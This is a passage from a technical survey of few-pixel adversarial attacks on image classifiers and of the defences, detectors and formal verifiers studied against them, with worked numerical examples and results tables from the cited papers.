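A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose a grey pixel of 0.50 has eight neighbours with values from 0.48 to 0.53, and an attacker turns it white (1.00). The nine values in order are now 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 1.00, so the filter outputs 0.51. Without the attack, it would have output 0.50, so the filter reduces the attacker's change from 0.50 to 0.01.

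The filter also erases real details that are one pixel wide, and a 32 × 32 picture has many of these. It protects less when several changed pixels fall in the same neighbourhood.

Feature squeezing smooths a picture and reduces its number of colours. It runs the model on both the original and the simplified picture and flags the picture if the two answers differ too much. Reducing the colours does little by itself against pixel attacks, which often use extreme colours anyway. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) lists earlier results for the label-only Pointwise attack on MNIST. The attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 11 to fool one that saw only black and white. On unaltered pictures, the ordinary network was 99.1% accurate and the black-and-white one 98.5%.

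Defences reduce clean accuracy more on colour photographs. Levine and Feizi remark that practical defences against few-pixel changes, including feature squeezing, often have less than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The undefended network they used for comparison had 93.02%.

A more selective defence repairs only the pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. Morshed and colleagues include pixel restoration and anomaly detection among the main defences against single-pixel attacks. Selective repair leaves most of the picture intact, but the defender has to decide how different a pixel must be before it is repaired. Su and colleagues' five-pixel attack, which penalised visible changes, altered each colour value by 20 to 25 steps on AllConv. A threshold of 50 steps would probably miss most of those pixels, while a threshold of 20 would also catch the edges of ordinary objects.

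### Training on changed pixels

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data, with their correct labels. It protects against few-pixel changes only if the training attack also makes few-pixel changes. On MNIST, the Pointwise attack needed a median of 4 pixels to fool a network trained against small changes to every pixel, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Kantchelian and colleagues saw the reverse with boosted trees, where training on few-pixel changes made the model easier to fool by the other measures of change size.

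Training against sparse changes is slow because every picture has to be attacked again on each pass through the data. With 50,000 pictures, 100 passes and an attack of only 100 queries, training would take 500 million queries. Gradient-based attacks need fewer steps, but the Sparse-RS tests showed that they are less reliable at choosing pixels. A network that resists a weak training attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

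Adversarial training can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports clean accuracy on ImageNet of 76.13% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.9% for an adversarially trained one. The second network was trained against small changes to the whole picture, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much training against sparse changes lowers clean accuracy.

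### A vote that a few pixels cannot overturn

Levine and Feizi's own defence, randomised ablation, comes with a proof. It classifies a picture as follows:

1. Choose *k* pixels at random and delete all the others. A special code marks the deleted pixels, so the network can't mistake them for black ones.
2. Classify what is left, using a network trained on such pictures.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new random choices.
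4. Return the most common label, or no label if the vote is too close.

Suppose the picture has *d* pixels and an attacker changes ρ of them. A copy that keeps none of the changed pixels is identical before and after the attack, so it gets the same label. There are C(d, k) ways to choose *k* pixels from *d*, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid every changed pixel. The share of votes that the attacker can influence is therefore at most

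Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

If the correct class has a share *p* of the votes and p − Δ is more than one half, it still wins after the attack.

A picture with nine pixels has 36 possible copies that keep only two, and each pixel appears in 8 of them. If 27 copies vote for the correct class, an attacker who changes one pixel can turn at most 8 of those votes, which leaves 19 of 36, still a majority. If the attacker changes two pixels, at least one of them appears in 15 copies, which could leave only 12 correct votes. The guarantee therefore covers one changed pixel but not two, although a two-pixel attack might still fail.

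The guarantee holds within its limit however the attacker chooses the pixels and their colours, so adapting the attack cannot break it. Real pictures have too many possible copies to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimated the vote from 10,000 random copies, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Data | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy with ablation | Changed pixels covered, median picture |
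|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.72% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.02% | 78.25% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.15% | 61.00% | 16 |

Misclassified pictures count as failures in the medians, so the certified accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 8 pixels is at least 50%. The ImageNet figures come from only 400 pictures.

Single-pixel attacks are well within these limits. On CIFAR-10, one pixel appears in 7.3% of the copies, so a picture is safe from any single-pixel change if the correct class gets more than 57.3% of the votes. Larger changes are harder to certify against. On MNIST, eight pixels can influence 38% of the votes, so the correct class needs nearly 88%. Twelve pixels can influence more than half the votes, so no picture can be certified against twelve-pixel changes, even if the vote is unanimous. Keeping more pixels improves clean accuracy but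 weakens the guarantee. With 100 pixels kept on MNIST, clean accuracy rises to 98.75% and the median certificate falls to 4 pixels.

The Pointwise attack changed a median of 31 pixels to defeat the MNIST defence, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison. For a typical picture, the smallest successful change therefore lies between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 that the attack found.

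### Learned repair programs

Randomised ablation is slow because it classifies thousands of copies of every picture. In 2025, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, proposed a defence that adds almost no running time. It repairs the network's features, the few hundred numbers the last layer uses to choose a class, and leaves the pixels unchanged. An attack often changes some features much more than others. If a heavily affected feature normally rises and falls with a less affected one, the defence can replace the first with the second.

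A repair program has up to ten instructions, such as setting feature 3 to the value of feature 100 plus 3.267. The method samples a million programs of each length and scores them on 750 training pictures and their attacked versions. It keeps 30 good programs and picks one at random for each query.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Pixle is another black-box attack that changes few pixels.

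| Attack | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixle | None | 71.04% | 10.71% |
| Pixle | Randomised ablation | 35.13% | 32.53% |
| Pixle | Repair programs | 69.98% | 40.75% |
| Sparse-RS | None | 71.79% | 6.56% |
| Sparse-RS | Randomised ablation | 35.73% | 34.47% |
| Sparse-RS | Repair programs | 70.46% | 65.0% |

Repair programs reduced clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, while randomised ablation reduced it by about 36 points. Ablation did much worse here than in Levine and Feizi's own ImageNet test, which used a larger network.

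Further tests with the Square Attack suggest that much of the protection comes from choosing the program at random. A single fixed program did not improve robust accuracy. When the defence instead generated a completely random program for each query, clean accuracy dropped to 27.09%, but the attack lowered it only to 26.21%. Randomness apparently disrupts the attack, and learning the programs prevents them from severely reducing the classifier's accuracy.

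Both pixel attacks ran at their default settings, which assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same query. PopSkipJump overcame several other randomised defences by allowing for inconsistent answers, so an adapted attack might lower the 65.0% considerably.

### Small random noise

The simplest way to make answers less accurate is to add a little random noise to each picture before classifying it. In the nine-pixel example, raising and lowering one pixel by 0.01 gave margins that differed by 0.012. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all nine pixels, each margin typically shifts by 0.018, and the difference between two margins by 0.025, about twice the difference the attacker wants to measure. Reducing this noise to a quarter of that difference requires averaging about 72 repetitions, which takes 144 queries instead of 2.

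Byun and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy the noise costs:

| Noise, as a share of full brightness | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.34% | 76.13% |
| 0.001 | 91.33% | 76.10% |
| 0.01 | 90.57% | 75.47% |
| 0.02 | 87.56% | 73.91% |

One argument is that averaging the model's answers over the noise may not recover its true output. For example, a function that sums the squares of its inputs is 0 when every input is zero, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 150,528 inputs raises the average to about 15. However, the noise raises the average by the same amount everywhere, so the gradient of the average is still correct. A gradient-based attacker needs only that gradient, so in this example the noise just forces the attacker to make more queries.

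*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that how much the defender's noise hinders an attack depends on its size relative to the attacker's test steps. When both were 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed. Larger steps reduce the noise's relative size, but they can also weaken the attack. On ImageNet, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

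Qin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. It grows with (α + 0.71)², where α is the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's, so it is about six times as large when the two are equal as when the defender adds no noise. But as *Dashed Line Defense* points out, a defender needs a lower bound, which would show that an attacker can't succeed with fewer than a certain number of queries.

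Noise disrupts label-only attacks too, but it gave almost no protection against PopSkipJump, which allows for it.

### Altered probabilities

A service can also leave the picture alone and change the scores it returns. The predicted label stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't fall. One such defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals six logits wide, if an attack lowers the true margin from 5 to 1, the reported margin rises from 1 to 5, so the attack discards a useful change.

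This version, AAA-linear, is predictable, which an adapted attacker can exploit. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the straight lines with waves. Dashed Line Defense (DLD) cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between two rules, one rising and one falling. At its default settings, DLD shows a true margin of 5 as 0.3 but one of 4.9 as 5.2, so the attacker can't tell from a lower number whether the picture has moved closer to the boundary.

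The DLD experiments attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with the Square Attack, allowing an L∞ change of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They then repeated the test with three adapted versions. These are the results for WideResNet-50:

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | After the fixed attack | After the most damaging adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 97.4% | 46.4% | 52.8% |
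| Input noise, 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA-linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA-sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Without a defence, the fixed attack left only 1.6% of the pictures correctly classified. The fixed attack alone would have ranked AAA-linear first, but it came last against the adapted attacks. The figures for input noise hardly fell, but the adapted attacks targeted altered scores, not noise, so these figures are weak evidence of how well noise would resist an attack designed for it. The 60.9% for DLD is also only an upper limit, because the same people designed the defence and the attacks on it.

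The fixed attack fooled the network defended by DLD on 27.7% of the pictures, although DLD comes with a proof that this attack almost never succeeds, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a randomised version of DLD and assumes that every picture starts with a large margin and that no single step changes the scores much. Many real pictures evidently don't meet these conditions.

Altering the scores also harms honest users. With two classes, reporting a margin of 0.3 logits instead of the true 5 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 57%. A doctor or a driver-assistance system that relies on the confidence would then be using a wrong value, even though the label is correct.

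Changing or hiding the scores does nothing against label-only attacks, because the label still changes at the same decision boundary. An attacker facing DLD could ignore the scores and use a label-only attack such as DPAttack, which nearly always succeeded within 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 at the same size limit. To stop such an attack, the defender has to change the labels some queries receive, move the boundary or refuse to answer.

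### Detectors that compare queries

A label-only attack still has to submit many similar pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing earlier queries and checking whether new ones resemble them too closely. The detector's comparisons were slow, and it deleted the stored queries after each detection on the assumption that the operator would ban the account, but attackers can open new accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues tested this detector on CIFAR-10 in *Blacklight* (2020). It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

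Blacklight itself compares short fingerprints of the pictures:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, in steps of 50.
2. Slide a window along the list of values, 20 at a time for CIFAR-10, and turn the contents of each window into a number called a hash. A secret ingredient stops outsiders from predicting the hashes.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, from any account.

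This defence should work especially well against single-pixel searches. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows, and changing the three colour values of one pixel affects at most 60 of them. Two queries that each change a different pixel therefore share at least 96% of their windows, and about 48 of their 50 hashes should match. Nearly all of the 40,400 queries in a full run of Su and colleagues' search would look like repeats.

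Li, Shan and colleagues ran five attacks on four datasets, and Blacklight detected every attack. On ImageNet, it flagged 94.9% to 99.9% of the queries. It first flagged most attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the Boundary Attack after an average of 48. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures caused a false alarm.

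The detector also held up when its designers adapted the attacks themselves. On CIFAR-10, for example, they altered the queries of the NES attack in several ways, and Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. Outsiders later did much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, tested a newer adaptive method against three detectors, including their own, QPA:

| Detector | Success of adapted attacks |
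|---|---|
| PIHA, also based on picture similarity | 87.72% |
| Blacklight | 77.63% |
| QPA | 4.08% |

QPA, published in 2025, analyses groups of queries instead of pairs. It builds a graph by linking each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack typically tries many small changes around one picture, then moves on and repeats the process, so its graph grows like a tree, while ordinary queries form only scattered links. QPA first checks how similar the linked queries are, then uses a neural network to classify the graph's shape. Its false-alarm rate was 0.04%. The adapted method predates QPA and was designed to evade detectors that check one query at a time, so the 4.08% may rise once attackers target the graph.

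### False alarms from similar pictures

False-alarm rates depend on what honest users send. The test pictures in datasets such as CIFAR-10 are mostly unrelated, but a security camera sends almost the same picture all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight and a new detector on such sequences. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged out of 100 of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The first number is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet.

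| Sequences | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera frames | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight at its default settings flagged nearly every camera. Tuning removed the false alarms but also let about half of the attacks through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proved upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity detectors, showing that this trade-off is general.

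The new detector avoids much of the trade-off because, after collecting similar queries, it also checks whether the model's probabilities for them follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift, whereas it should vary at random for camera frames. The operator can always see these probabilities, even if the service returns only labels. The method might still confuse an attack with a camera scene that changes gradually, such as a street at dusk.

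In a test with 20 pictures from each dataset, adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries against the new detector's first stage alone. Against Blacklight, they succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures, but on none from CIFAR-10. With only 20 pictures, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Detectors work best against attacks that take many queries. The new detector needed up to 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. When DPAttack succeeded within 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, it used a median of 36, so many such attacks could finish before the detector identifies them. An attacker who prepares the picture on a surrogate model may need to submit only one query, leaving a similarity detector with no earlier queries to compare it with.

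## Exhaustive search and formal proof

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. In the 25-pixel tests on ResNet-18, for example, simulated annealing fooled the network on most of the pictures where differential evolution had failed. An evaluation can avoid relying on the attacker's skill by trying every permitted change or by proving that none works.

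### Every single-pixel change to 10,000 digits

Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, tested every possible single-pixel change to each of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures. They gave each pixel each of the 256 brightness values in turn and checked whether the predicted label changed. That makes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 pictures per test picture, of which 784 are identical to the original. They searched three convolutional networks this way, with about 2 billion predictions for each.

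The most thoroughly described network misclassified 0.22% of the unaltered pictures, but changing a single pixel could change its label for 216 pictures (2.16%). For the other 97.84%, the search proves that no single-pixel change to a whole-number brightness alters the label. Across the three networks, the single-pixel rate was 3 to 10 times the ordinary error rate.

The 2.16% may include some pictures that the network had already misclassified. The search compares each new label with the network's original prediction rather than the true digit, so it also counts pictures where changing one pixel corrects a wrong prediction. At most 22 pictures can be affected, so the true rate among correctly classified pictures is between 1.94% and 2.16%.

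This is far below the 22.6% to 35.2% that Su and colleagues found on correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, even though their search, unlike this exhaustive one, could miss attacks. Digits are easier to tell apart than animals and vehicles, and a grey pixel has only one value to change.

The exhaustive search needs only the model's labels, so an outsider could run it too. Google's image service once accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate searching one digit image would take just under two hours.

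### Shortcuts based on runs of vulnerable pixels

Vulnerable pixels were usually next to other vulnerable pixels, and the brightness values that fooled the network were usually close together. In 99.02% of cases, at least five consecutive values fooled the network, so testing every fifth value will find those attacks with a fifth of the queries. The two outermost rings of pixels make up 27% of the picture but contained only 3.9% of the attacks.

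Nam and Kil also found that 94.53% of attacks belonged to a horizontal or vertical run of at least two pixels. They concluded that testing every other pixel in both directions, a quarter of the total, would find 94.53% of attacks. That doesn't follow, because a search that tests only even rows and even columns misses a horizontal pair in an odd row. A checkerboard pattern would catch every horizontal or vertical pair, but it tests half of the pixels.

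Their tests of shortened searches are a better guide. On the network with 216 vulnerable pictures, a search that tested every tenth brightness value and left out the border found 99.1% of the attacks in a tenth of the time a full search took. Also skipping every other pixel in one direction cut the time to 1/22 of the full search, but found only 89.4%. These percentages match 214 and 193 of the 216 pictures, so they apparently count pictures, not pixels. A shortened search is useful for finding attacks, but if it fails, that doesn't prove that no attack exists, as with any other failed attack.

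Nam and Kil compared the full search only with these shorter versions, so their results don't show how many of the 216 pictures differential evolution would have missed.

### Colour and extra pixels

A 32 × 32 colour picture has 17 billion single-pixel variants, more than eight times as many as Nam and Kil tested on one network for all 10,000 digits together. Trying only the eight extreme colours at each pixel reduces the number to 8,192, which an ordinary graphics processor can test in seconds. But a network's score can peak at an intermediate colour, so a picture that passes this test may still be vulnerable.

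Changing more pixels is an even bigger problem for exhaustive search. A 28 × 28 greyscale picture has about 20 billion two-pixel variants. With five pixels, there are 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose the positions alone, and including brightness gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ variants, too many for any computer to test one at a time.

### Bounding the margin

A verifier is a program that proves properties of a network. It reads the network's parameters instead of submitting pictures, and calculates a lower bound on the margin that holds for every picture in a set. If that bound is positive, no picture in the set can fool the network. For single-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, 1,024 such proofs would be enough, each covering all 16.8 million colours of one pixel.

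The calculation bounds each neuron's output with straight lines. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input *x* to such a neuron can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the output never exceeds the line (*x* + 1)/2. At *x* = 0 this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. If the input can only vary from −0.1 to 0.1, the corresponding line allows 0.05 at the same point. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the bound gets looser as the set of permitted changes grows. A negative bound therefore leaves open whether an adversarial example exists.

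### Covering designs

When the attacker may change *t* pixels, the verifier can save work by proving that the label stays the same however the pixels in a larger set change. This also proves that the label stays the same when any *t* pixels in that set change. To cover every possible choice of *t* pixels, the verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets in which every group of *t* pixels lies inside at least one set.

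Suppose a picture has seven pixels and the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven sets of three contain all of them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Seven proofs can replace 21. If the proof fails for {1,2,3}, the verifier splits that set into {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} and tries again.

A verifier needs far fewer sets if each one is larger. To cover every group of five pixels in an MNIST image, it needs at least 1.15 million sets of 50 pixels, or at least about 32,000 sets of 100. But larger sets have looser bounds, so more of the proofs fail.

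Calzone, published in 2023, was the first verifier to use this idea for few-pixel attacks. It works as follows:

1. Test random sets of different sizes to estimate how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Calculate which set sizes should give the shortest total time.
3. Cover the picture with sets of the chosen size and try to prove each one safe.
4. Split each set that fails into smaller sets, again using a covering design.
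5. If a set of exactly *t* pixels still fails, give it to a mixed-integer solver, the kind of exact method that Kantchelian and colleagues used on trees. The solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

With enough time, this procedure always reaches a definite answer. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which allows the first sets to differ in size. CoVerD predicts the mix of sizes in each candidate covering and uses the prediction to choose the covering that should be fastest.

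### Counting only the pixels an attacker can change

Calzone and CoVerD both let every pixel in a set change at once, although the attacker can change only *t* of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes this overestimate of the attacker's power. Its verifier takes a linear bound on the margin, calculates how far each pixel could lower that bound, and adds the *t* largest reductions to get the worst case.

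Suppose an attacker may change three pixels of a nine-pixel picture. The bound is 0.43 for the original picture, and changing the individual pixels could lower it by 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| What the verifier subtracts | Total | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of all nine pixels | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Three times the largest effect | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| The three largest effects | 0.37 | 0.06 |

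Only the last calculation proves the picture safe. The middle row corresponds to a simpler region that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also analysed. For pictures with many pixels, this region has almost the same volume as the smallest convex region containing all the permitted changes, but it gives a much weaker bound because the small extra volume includes sharp corners, and a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner.

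With the exact sum, CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

### FocusBranch

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can fix only one changed pixel and let the others be anywhere in the image. On MNIST, one successful proof of this kind covers 15.5 billion groups of five pixels.

If the attacker in the nine-pixel example may change four pixels, the four largest effects add up to 0.44, so the bound is −0.01 and the proof fails. But if one of the four is the pixel with an effect of 0.05, the largest possible total is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.42, and the bound is positive. The bound is also positive if the group includes any of the four pixels with smaller effects. Five proofs therefore rule out 125 of the 126 possible groups and leave only the group of the four strongest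 pixels.

When a proof with one fixed pixel fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel. It needs to test a pair only if the proof for each pixel alone failed. It can also use covering designs, and it samples both approaches on each picture before choosing where to start.

The main tests used 100 pictures per network, with a limit of 30 minutes per picture. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 367 of 421 candidate instances (87.2%) on six fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Successful proofs on these networks took 75 seconds on average. On five convolutional networks, it verified 274 of 319 instances (85.9%), and successful proofs took 151 seconds on average.

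A candidate instance is a picture that the network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example within the pixel limit is known. Deng and colleagues excluded pictures that σ-zero, a strong white-box method, had successfully attacked, as well as those for which any verifier had already found an adversarial example. This avoids wasted work, but it removes the most vulnerable pictures from the percentages. FocusBranch verified 61% of all correctly classified pictures on the fully connected networks and 60% on the convolutional ones.

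The next table combines the 11 networks and counts all 1,058 cases in which a network classified a picture correctly.

| Pixels changed | Adversarial example known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2% | 88.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 60.6% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 38.9% | 34.7% | 26.4% |

With three pixels, attacks and proofs together settled every case, so the share of vulnerable pictures is known exactly. With five, the share is between 30.1% and 39.4%. With six, the range is much wider because the verifier ran out of time on more than a quarter of the cases.

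Earlier verifiers decided far fewer cases under the same time limit. With five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 candidates, the version with the exact sum verified 375, and CoVerD verified 100. The limit put CoVerD at a disadvantage because its designers had allowed five hours per picture.

Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many sets at once on graphics processors. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing, FocusBranch still verified more cases than the improved CoVerD on fully connected networks (292 against 197), but fewer on convolutional networks (140 against 155). Fixing pixels one by one helps little on convolutional networks because their bounds often depend on only a few pixels, and an attacker who can place the unfixed pixels anywhere can still choose nearly all of the influential ones.

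A proof also depends on the software being correct. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, an open-source verification library, reported some pictures as safe although other programs had found adversarial examples for them. The method is sound, but the code assumed input values between 0 and 1, and some of the networks use a different scale.

### Why attacks succeed so much more often on other networks

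The verification rate near 87% contrasts with the attacks on ImageNet, where Sparse-RS raised ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8% by changing 50 pixels. The choice of pictures explains some of the difference, since attack papers don't leave out pictures on which another attack has already fooled the network. The number of changed values also matters, because 50 colour pixels contain 150 values and five grey pixels contain five.

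The verification tests also used networks that were unusually easy to verify, because Deng and colleagues had retrained five of the six fully connected networks to resist few-pixel changes. The remaining differences come mostly from the dataset and network size.

FocusBranch's verification rate can differ greatly between datasets, even when both contain small grey pictures. With five changed pixels, it verified 96% of the candidates on the convolutional MNIST networks but only 64% on the Fashion-MNIST ones. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only ten pictures, with three changed pixels. Five of the pictures were candidates, and FocusBranch verified four. This sample is too small to estimate how common vulnerable colour pictures are.

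The largest network in the tests had 34,688 neurons. On it, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates for three changed pixels within a one-hour limit. By comparison, the first layer of ResNet-50 alone produces 802,816 values for a 224 × 224 picture. Randomised ablation can certify ImageNet pictures, but the certificate covers only the result of its own vote, not an ordinary network's answer.

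The main obstacle to verifying an ordinary ImageNet network against single-pixel attacks is keeping the bounds tight through so many layers and neurons. The number of positions is a smaller problem, since 50,176 proofs, one per pixel, would cover every position and every colour. Until verifiers can keep the bounds tight enough, researchers can prove that particular ImageNet pictures are vulnerable to a single-pixel change, but they can't establish how many are safe.

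## Why small changes and few queries are enough

An attack or a proof can show whether a particular picture is vulnerable, but not why so many pictures are. Explaining that means showing why small changes that fool the model exist and why an attacker can find them using only the model's answers. Both are easiest to see in a model that only multiplies and adds.

### When one pixel is enough

A linear score is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a picture has 1,000 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, and its margin is a linear score of 0.5. The table shows how much an attacker can reduce the margin by changing every pixel by 0.05, or by changing only the most influential pixel across the whole range.

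| Weights | Every pixel moves by 0.05 | The best pixel moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| One 0.6, the rest 0 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| One 0.6, the rest 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, changing all the pixels slightly closes the margin, but changing a single pixel can't. An attacker would have to change at least 50. If one pixel has a weight of 0.6, changing that pixel alone by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 is enough. Because its weight is positive, the pixel has to get darker, so it must start at 0.83 or above.

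Changing one pixel is therefore enough when its weight times how far its value can change exceeds the margin. For a colour pixel, the attacker adds up this product for red, green and blue. For several pixels, the attacker adds up the largest of these totals.

For small changes to its input, a neural network is approximately linear, with the gradient acting as the weights. This approximation is less accurate for a single-pixel attack, because the gradient may change between the pixel's original colour and a very different one.

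### Many small effects or one large one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation on a linear model with many small weights. If a picture has *n* values and the weights have average size *m*, moving each value by ε can change the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with *n*, even though each value still moves by only ε. They argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear to be fooled in the same way.

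Their main evidence was that a single step based on this idea can fool a classifier. When the step moved the pixels by 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007, too small to see, changed a deep network's prediction.

Su and colleagues took their single-pixel results as a sign that this accumulation might not be necessary, but invisible changes still need it. Changing one pixel with a weight of 0.6 by 0.007 would lower the margin by only 0.004. The pixels in Su and colleagues' successful attacks changed by an average of 123 to 158 brightness steps per colour, about half the full range. A spread-out change needs a large total of weights, while a single-pixel change needs one pixel with a large product of weight and room to change. In the example, a model can meet either condition without the other.

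A nearly linear score could even account for many of the single-pixel successes. If the weights of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values follow a normal distribution, changing the best pixel can shift the score about as much as moving every value by two-thirds of a brightness step. Many pictures are that close to the boundary, since Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack needed a median change of about 0.6 steps per value on CIFAR-10. Few pixels can move across the whole range, so by this estimate single-pixel attacks should succeed on fewer than half of the pictures. This fits the 23% to 35% success that Su and colleagues found on correctly classified pictures, though the agreement is only rough because the networks were different.

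The linear explanation has other problems. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. Kantchelian and colleagues' tree ensembles were easy to fool even though their output changes in steps.

High dimension alone isn't enough either. Suppose each of the 1,000 pixels becomes four identical ones, and the model divides each weight by four. An attacker still has to change every pixel by 0.05, though there are now 4,000 of them. The pixel with a weight of 0.6 has become four pixels with weights of 0.15, and changing just one of them can't close the margin. This may partly explain why single-pixel attacks work less well on large pictures.

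A changed label counts as a mistake only if the true class stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works through the case where the classifier and the true class both follow linear rules. In that case, adversarial examples exist for a picture if it is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one.

### How one changed pixel spreads through a network

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced how changing one pixel changes the label. They ran a ResNet on the original and altered pictures and calculated the difference between the two outputs at each layer. In a successful attack, the difference started at one point and spread. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions.

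This is expected from a stack of convolutional layers, because each filter that covers the pixel passes the change to several positions in the next layer, where other filters pass it on again. In the linear approximation, a pixel's weight is therefore the sum of its effects along very many paths. Many small effects may still be adding up, but inside the network instead of across the pixels of the image.

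However, a change can spread through the network without altering the label. One failed change spread about as strongly as a successful one and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. Another spread strongly but lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su averaged the differences over 318 successful attacks and 682 failures and could hardly tell the two groups apart. The label depends on whether the difference favours another class when it reaches the output, which can't be judged from the size of the difference alone.

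(The 2019 formula subtracts the altered output from the original and keeps the largest result, so it can miss places where the output rose. The 2020 workshop version uses absolute differences.)

For each successful attack among 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Vargas and Su also applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels and, separately, to a random pixel.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
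| Success of the original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

They concluded that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the areas of the picture that individual neurons respond to, rather than in single pixels. Adjacent pixels share most of these areas. With a 3 × 3 filter, each pixel falls within nine positions of the filter and shares six of them with the pixel beside it. But the filter gives the two pixels different weights, which may be why two-thirds of the moved changes failed.

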